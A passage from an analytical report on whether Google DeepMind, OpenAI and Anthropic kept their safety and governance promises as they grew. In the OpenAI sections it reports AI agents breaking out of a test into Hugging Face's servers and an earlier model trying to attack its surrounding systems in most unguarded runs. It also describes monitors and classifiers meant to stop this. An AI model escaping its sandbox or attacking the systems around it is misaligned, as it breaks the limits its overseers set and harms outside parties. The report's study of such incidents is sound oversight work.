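The promises about who would control DeepMind failed first. By April 2021, the ethics board had faded and the talks on independence had ended. This was 19 months before ChatGPT, and no rival was threatening Google's main business, so competition explains the failure poorly. Michels's theory explains it better, since executives of a successful organisation avoided a body that could have overruled them. But DeepMind's dependence on a single owner explains it at least as well, and one case is not enough to tell which explanation is better.

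Google kept its weapons pledge through years of growing market power, as Alphabet's revenue rose from $137 billion in 2018 to $350 billion in 2024. It dropped the pledge a little over two years after ChatGPT's release and gave competition as a reason, though it meant competition between countries at least as much as between companies. Government pressure is another possible explanation, since a new American administration had taken office two weeks earlier and the market for military AI was growing.

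Google has faced strong competition for as long as its safety framework has existed, so there is no less competitive period to compare. The framework's weaker wording on pauses and rivals and the hurried release of Gemini 2.5 Pro both fit the view that competition weakens promises. A company can have market power in one business and very little in the one where it has made its promises. Google's dominance in search did not give it a secure lead in chatbots, where it was trying to catch up with OpenAI and competing with Anthropic, in which it had also invested.

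In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, listed Google DeepMind among four developers that had weakened or dropped promises to pause (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Less than three months later, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, citing safety concerns (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). By then the framework did not require Google to put a model on hold, and the decision went against commercial pressure to release it. The decision limited access, but Google did not promise to stop developing the model or to keep it from the public for any set time.

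## OpenAI from charity to public benefit corporation

Google was rich long before it made the promises it later weakened. OpenAI made its first promises when it had no product, customers or revenue, so its record shows more directly what happens to a developer's promises as it grows. Four of its commitments are specific enough to track from their original wording. OpenAI promised that a nonprofit would control the company. It also promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence, to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research, and to stop developing a model that became too dangerous for its safeguards.

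| Date | What OpenAI promised or changed | Its size at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Founding as a nonprofit | $1 billion in pledges, no revenue |
| April 2018 | Charter, with the promise to stop competing | No product on sale |
| March 2019 | Cap on investors' profits | About 100 staff |
| July 2023 | A fifth of computing power for safety research | Valued at about $29 billion |
| December 2023 | Preparedness Framework | Revenue of about $2 billion a year |
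| April 2025 | Framework revised | Valued at $300 billion |
| October 2025 | Restructuring, end of the profit cap | Valued at $500 billion |
| August 2026 | Training pause, plan to rewrite the framework | Valued at $852 billion in March |

### Control by a nonprofit

OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, wrote in 2015 that it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The nonprofit was promised $1 billion but, by OpenAI's later account, received about $130 million in donations.

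By 2017 the founders had concluded they needed far more money for computing power, and they argued over who should control a company that could raise it. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, quotes an email in which Brockman and Sutskever told Musk it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". Musk left the board in February 2018.

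In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's board. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It supplied OpenAI's computing power but had no seat on the board.

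A cap of 100 times is generous, but anyone can check the number. In 2023, however, The Economist reported that OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years. The public learned of this change from the press, although OpenAI had announced the original cap on its website.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The 2019 structure was designed to give the board this power, and investors had no vote on its use.

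Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees threatened to go. Many of them were hoping to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and Fortune (2024) describes all three as focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

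The board still had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but that power failed because OpenAI's employees and Microsoft, which supplied its computers, would not accept the dismissal. Michels described a similar case in which Italian socialist deputies resigned and their voters promptly re-elected most of them. *The Enlightened Absolutists* draws on the political economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who argued that England's limits on royal borrowing lasted after 1688 because the main players had reasons to respect them. At OpenAI, the employees and Microsoft stood to gain by overriding the board.

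The directors explained their decision so poorly that employees may have been objecting to how the board acted rather than defending growth. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that it resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore weak evidence that commercial interests overrode safety concerns, and much better evidence that a board can have little practical power over a chief executive once the company depends on others for money and computing power.

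### What the restructuring kept

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Under this plan the nonprofit would have owned shares in the company but no longer controlled it.

Investors had asked for a change of this kind. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly demand their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank said it could halve a planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year. Evidence of funding pressure is seldom this clear. Greece's central bank lenders, for example, only had to stop lending more to exert it.

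In spring 2025, former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Both officials had a say because state law protects the assets of charities. In May, after talks with their offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them. Under conditions set by Delaware's attorney general, the directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, remains under the foundation.

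OpenAI also removed the profit cap. Altman argued that the cap had made sense when a single developer seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. The foundation may not have lost money from the change at first, because few investors were near their caps at a valuation of $500 billion. The foundation also received the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. But OpenAI had designed the cap for a future in which AI made a few investors extremely rich, and the old rule would have given the public far more in that future than the new one.

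The nonprofit therefore still has formal control, which is weaker than it was in 2019 but stronger than OpenAI proposed in 2024. The attorneys general deserve much of the credit. OpenAI's leaders had to satisfy two public officials whom they could neither appoint nor replace, much as the Greens' leaders had to win over a congress.

The foundation's control over the company is less certain in practice. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so dismissing that board would have meant removing themselves from it.

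A stock market listing would test the arrangement further. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, and Altman called a listing the most likely path given the company's capital needs. New shareholders would not get the foundation's power to appoint directors, but Microsoft and the employees also lacked that power when they pressed the board to reinstate Altman in 2023. OpenAI has since added other computing suppliers and large customers, including the Pentagon under an agreement of February 2026, so no single partner has quite as much influence over it as Microsoft had then.

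### The promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI was concerned that a race late in AGI development might leave developers no time for safety precautions.

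OpenAI gave up nothing when it made the promise, but keeping it now would mean giving up one of the most valuable businesses in the world just as it was about to become even more valuable.

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause or said that any rival qualifies. The nearest thing was in November 2023, when the directors who had dismissed Altman asked Anthropic about a merger and Anthropic declined. There is no sign that the directors were acting under the charter.

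*The Enlightened Absolutists* counts the charter among documents that "have blown in the wind in the face of commercial reality". That is hard to show for this clause, because it is so hard to break. OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and the rival must get close before OpenAI does. Two evenly matched companies could race all the way to AGI without triggering such a promise, even though a close race is the concern stated in the charter.

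The clause barely counts as a commitment under this report's definition, because no outsider could use the number it contains to show that OpenAI had broken it. It is probably best described as a promise that has been neither kept nor broken and that looks less and less likely to matter. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's later proposal for shared safety thresholds, which addresses the same fear by asking all developers to hold back together instead of asking one to step aside.

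### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

The promise could be read in several ways. OpenAI did not say whether the team would get its share of computing power evenly over time or mostly at the end. The words "to date" also fixed the amount at a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if its computing power later grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to a fiftieth of the total.

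Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, the week OpenAI launched a new flagship model, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never got close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

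OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the matter. It could say that safety work elsewhere in the company counts, and the four years do not end until July 2027. Still, the team that was to receive the computing power no longer exists, and its former leader complained of shortages. On the evidence available, OpenAI was failing to keep this promise within ten months and has let it lapse since. (The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 also costs roughly 20%, but of the computing used to run the models it monitors, which is a different quantity.)

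Other people who left described a wider change. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and that the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Miles Brundage cited limits on publishing as one reason for leaving. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Aleksander Mądry, whom OpenAI reassigned, had at one point been the only empowered person there in a safety-focused role.

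People who resign are more likely to be unhappy than people who stay, so their accounts may be exaggerated. There was also a bias in the other direction, because some former employees had probably kept quiet to protect their shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to take away the shares of those who refused. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

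This case fits fairly well with the second expectation, about promises that cost financiers money, because chips used for safety experiments cannot also serve customers or train the next product. But a company with a comfortable lead could have spared the chips more easily, so the case fits the view that competition erodes promises about equally well.

### The first Preparedness Framework and its revision

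OpenAI published its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December 2023, a month after the board crisis. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a catalogue of AI rules, summarises the policy as limiting the release or development of models according to their risk. The policy scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cyberattacks and persuasion. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards, and develop it further only if it scored high or lower. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, welcomed the separate thresholds for release and further training.

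In April 2025, OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which gave less priority to safety drills. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying that other policies handled it better. The first version had called for tests at every doubling of effective training compute, on versions of the model specially trained to bring out dangerous abilities. The second mainly requires tests before release, and tests during development where forecasts justify them. It mentions the special training only as an example of what might suit a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) OpenAI plans to publish.

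Other clauses became stricter or clearer. A model with High abilities now needs security against theft while OpenAI is still developing it. If those abilities are in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's comparison of the two versions, found that the new one had a more sensible structure and paid much better attention to misbehaving models. But it also said the text "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

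The new competitor clause drew more criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported. The clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

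These conditions make OpenAI's clause stricter than Google's, which requires no announcement, though both tie a developer's safeguards to those of its rivals. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause.

With the revision, OpenAI also said it would continue to publish its findings with each frontier model release. The day before, it had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. Google had already similarly defended the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling that release experimental.

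The framework leaves final decisions to the chief executive or someone he designates. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders choose its members and can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the 2025 Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI added that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In May 2026 it published a separate document on complying with Californian and European law, and said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had still not had to apply the rule on Critical models.

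### The pause of August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a separate model it was still developing. Three statements over the following weeks describe the training it stopped, most of which was reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward.

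| What OpenAI paused | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, right after the July incident | A limited route for running code opened "fairly quickly", the rest case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Astra work that fell short of new security requirements, from 7 August | As each task met them; many were still on hold on 18 August |
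| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI paused only some of the work on its newest models. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did Astra work that met the new requirements. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development because of safety concerns.

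It is less clear which rule required the pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that under the framework OpenAI had to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, and Fortune reported something similar. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to the July incident. The 7 August restrictions follow more directly from the framework.

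On a strict reading, once Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI should have halted all further development of the model until it had specified suitable standards. OpenAI could answer that in early August it merely could not rule that level out, and that it introduced stricter controls the same day. But the published framework details security controls only for the High level. OpenAI seems to have worked out its Critical standard while applying it, and outsiders cannot check whether the standard was ready before work continued. OpenAI had also not made the update it expected to make before a model got this far.

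Even so, this is the best evidence in OpenAI's record that a company can keep an expensive promise as it grows. OpenAI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and had strong rivals. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI could have cited the competitor clause to argue for lower safeguards, but it raised them instead.

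The promise was probably not the only reason OpenAI paused. It also had an embarrassing failure to answer for and its own systems to protect, and a US senator soon wrote to it about conduct that "could be considered a federal crime". The pause was also short, at two weeks. The case shows that a company under competitive pressure can pause, but we can't tell whether OpenAI would have done so because of its framework alone.

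### On what terms Astra came out

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In its tests the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, as the framework requires for release, and has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and then to defenders in an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users would get a model that refused more requests. In tests with prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, leaving the rest for other safeguards to catch. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time.

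The second set of conditions concerned the model's own conduct. OpenAI added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop tasks that look unauthorised. It also used the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the July incident to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra did not try in any run.

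These are OpenAI's own tests, and its leaders decided that the results were good enough. The framework allows this because it calls for safeguards without setting a pass mark, the weakness the critic of the 2025 version had pointed out.

### A framework in the course of revision

In its 18 August announcement, OpenAI also said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its current safety framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Although wariness is reasonable when a company rewrites a rule in the same month that the rule first becomes a burden, OpenAI had evidence that this one fell short. The framework concentrated on release, and the July incident happened before release.

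OpenAI has since proposed stricter requirements. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary of the guidelines by 卜, explains that a member of another team would write a report looking for flaws in the argument. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review it, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would also stop automatically if nobody responded in time to a high-priority alarm.

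A veto would be a real change from the 2025 framework, in which the safety group can only advise. But the chief executive can replace the executives who hold it, and OpenAI called these initial guidelines that it expected to change and was still working on a framework to formalize them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, again describes the company's practice from training to release and is not published under the framework's name. For now OpenAI's stated practice is stricter than its 2025 commitments, so it could relax much of that practice without breaking them.

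OpenAI may have paused training a second time. On 29 September 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that the company had just suspended training of its latest models after more reports of agents behaving unexpectedly (*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则*). The site did not say for how long or under what rule.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe the violations.

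The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the July incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' behaviour open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

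Nobody outside OpenAI can say which account is right without the evidence from the investigation. An AI company has good reasons to protect some information, particularly about a security failure, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule with good intentions. A company could also use such a rule to get rid of inconvenient people, and OpenAI gave too little detail to rule that out.

The dispute followed an earlier one about outsiders' access. In September, a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the investigation's terms and let METR and another group, Redwood, see only one week of data. The dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

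The dismissals did not themselves breach any of the four commitments, but they may make it harder for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI is keeping them. The 2025 framework lets any employee report a suspected violation, and much of what the public knows about the computing promise came from people who had worked on it. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff and the public about their case would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

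## Anthropic's promise to pause

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 followed a security failure. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. This was the first such policy from any AI developer. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026 but still postponed training its next model that November. It publishes every version of its policy, so outsiders can see what each revision changed.

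### What early supporters heard

Some people believed that Anthropic, before it had any written policy, had made a simpler promise not to push the frontier, meaning it would not release models more capable than anyone else's. Their complaint became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given him the impression that the company would not push the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled thinking, after a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022, that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only its second-best ones.

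These are recollections of private conversations, and nobody seems to have produced a written version. Since more than one person came away with the same idea, Amodei probably did say something like it. The closest written statement is an essay from March 2023, in which Anthropic said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It also said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November, so Anthropic may have given up an early lead in a very large market by holding Claude back. But the essay's statement about AI progress was not a commitment, because Anthropic set no limit that anyone could check.

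Anthropic's employees seem to have made a similar distinction. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the 2026 revision, a critic recalled many conversations with them. In almost every one, the employees contrasted any "potential vague promises" about capabilities with the written policy, which they said was an explicit commitment that the critic should hold Anthropic to.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now defends being at the front. He argues that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices because they have to compete with it for staff and customers. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

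### The rule of September 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic classed its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to act on its own. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 and higher levels.

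Each level required safeguards against theft of the model and misuse by customers. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and at least every three months. It committed to "pause the scaling" of models, delay their release, or both if a model reached a capability threshold before the next level's safeguards were in place.

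A 2023 discussion, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that the policy "implicitly requires" a temporary pause if safeguards fall behind. Anthropic put this more strongly to the British government that autumn, calling the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in its *Responsible Capability Scaling*. The only exception was for an "extreme emergency" involving rivals, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

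### Five revisions and their timing

Anthropic revised the policy three times before the February 2026 rewrite and four times after it. Many of the changes were additions or clarifications. The table lists those that made, or may have made, the policy less demanding.

| Version | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests at least every three months | Every six months | The shorter interval rushed the tests | A week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
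| 2.0, October 2024 | Lower safeguards because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency" | Also if a rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | None in the change log | The same |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the tests for the next level before building models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Thresholds do not fall naturally into levels | Seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 |
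| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state | The main dangers at this level do not depend on insiders stealing the model | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause if Anthropic's own safeguards are inadequate | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | A lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace | About three weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 |
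| 3.4, July 2026 | Threshold for automated research: AI progress doubles | It doubles and seems likely to accelerate further | To catch the start of runaway self-improvement | A week before the cut-off date of a risk report |

The change to the testing interval has the best evidence behind it. In its revision log, Anthropic (2026) reports that it fell short of its own rules in the first year by finishing one round of tests three days late and by leaving basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests. It judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe. Anthropic had at least tried the old interval and found a problem with it, although doubling the interval also made another late round much less likely.

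The wider exception for rivals mattered more, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how a clause about emergencies became one about ordinary competition. Anthropic left this out of its long list of the 2024 version's most notable changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic kept that sentence in both 2025 versions. The pause therefore became conditional on rivals 16 months before the revision that angered people, while Anthropic kept describing it as unconditional.

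The May 2025 change looks worst for its timing, because Anthropic narrowed a security standard just over a week before it first had to meet it. Its reasoning may well be right, since the ASL-3 threshold for weapons was mostly about large numbers of people tricking a public model into helping them, and a few dishonest employees would not change that risk much. But Anthropic gave no evidence that the stricter standard had failed.

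### What the old rule cost

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It could no longer rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so.

The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous ones. In a prototype that Anthropic described early that year, similar classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24%. Anthropic also tightened its security against theft and paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers.

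In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it did all this alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It credits the policy with making staff treat the safeguards as a condition of launching a model. Anthropic does not appear to have paused training or publicly delayed a release under the old rule. The threat of a pause may still have got the safeguards finished on time, but nobody saw whether Anthropic would accept a long and expensive delay.

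### Version 3.0

Anthropic published its rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, on 24 February 2026, the same week it was refusing to allow the Pentagon two military uses of its models. The policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is largest for AI that can automate research, including research on AI. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states, or the developer's own insiders up to the chief executive, could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, records of all critical development work (with AI checking them for suspicious behaviour), systematic tests of its models' conduct, and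 public reports. It hopes to meet its recommendations for the industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix still contains a duty to delay that applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined at the time as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
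| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Yes, until its own safeguards are as good overall |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | No, but it must make a significant effort to match it |
| A close rival has weak safeguards, or Anthropic cannot tell | No |

The last row follows from the others, though Anthropic's text doesn't state it, and it describes the most likely situation. Leading developers have usually been within months of one another, and one careless competitor is enough to remove the duty to pause. Even when Anthropic is well ahead, the duty ends once its leaders believe it no longer is.

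In return, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals with target dates. These are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will grade its progress openly and try not to lower a goal just because it cannot meet it. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also produce a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models, including some it uses only internally, justify their risks. If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because rivals are taking similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of outside trustees) must both approve the report.

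The third addition is external review, which Anthropic must arrange only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential details.

Some protections disappeared in the rewrite. The previous policy required Anthropic to show that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals if the model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it abolished the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus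 4.6, so it did some of what the requirement would have demanded. Williams and Freund also noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation.

### The revisions since February

Since April, one of the later revisions has given outsiders more influence by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review and veto Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Anthropic also added an assurance that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix does not cover, but Anthropic says this addition changed nothing of substance.

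The May revision raised one part of the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and lowered another. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it has to be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is a higher bar. But the weapon now only has to be capable of causing a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, rather than a far worse one.

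In version 3.4, Anthropic also stopped promising an unredacted copy of each Risk Report to every employee with ordinary clearance. At least 200 people must get one, and the rest see a version with a few deletions. Anthropic said it had grown and needed to protect its most sensitive information better. The change is a small but clear example of administrative pressure, and it weakens one of the policy's safeguards, which relied on staff to object if the public version hid too much.

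Anthropic has met several of its new goals. By April it had launched the security research projects it had promised. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to match or beat the combined findings of outside testers.

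The external reviews have been useful, though Anthropic kept a good deal of control over them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluator METR under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it, but Anthropic did neither. Anthropic's policy gives reviewers more freedom when a review is compulsory. METR had much better access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

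### Erosion or learning?

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that it was easy to think the commitments were more binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic treats the change as abandoning earlier promises and asks how much Anthropic had benefited from people who relied on them. The critic also notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those promises.

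The texts support the critic. The policy contained the warning about rivals from the start, but the 2023 version covered only an extreme emergency, and the broader 2024 version was in a footnote. Meanwhile, Anthropic told a government that the pause was perhaps the policy's most notable feature, and its staff told critics to hold the company to it. Readers who took the commitment seriously read it as Anthropic had presented it. Even if a company has the right to rewrite a promise, the new version may still be weaker.

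One argument that Anthropic changed its promise because of what it learned is that the risk proved hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. This is evidence that the thresholds worked badly, and it justifies replacing them. It is a much weaker reason to remove the pause, because Anthropic had already dealt with uncertainty in May 2025 by applying the stricter safeguards without waiting for proof that they were needed.

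Anthropic's second argument is that a developer that pauses alone lets careless rivals set the pace. Williams and Freund largely agree. The prediction is reasonable, but Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". The company changed the rule because of drawbacks it expected, before the rule had caused any known delay.

Anthropic argued that some safeguards were out of reach for one company, citing the research institute RAND's judgment that its highest security standard, level 5, is "currently not possible". The quotation strongly supports that argument for level 5, but it does not show that level 4, the standard Anthropic moved from its own duties to its recommendations, is impossible.

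A third argument is that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. With less at stake now, the company can be more candid, and it can use the Risk Reports to do so. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but later viewed it more favorably for roughly this reason, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They still thought the company could have promised more regardless of what rivals did, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for releasing its most capable models.

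Anthropic learned from its first two years, and the public now gets more information. But Anthropic still weakened its commitment to pause, though it did so openly and published its reasons. Under the new policy, the public can learn from a report that a model is dangerous, but that finding alone does not oblige Anthropic to hold the model back.

### A threshold met, and a delay

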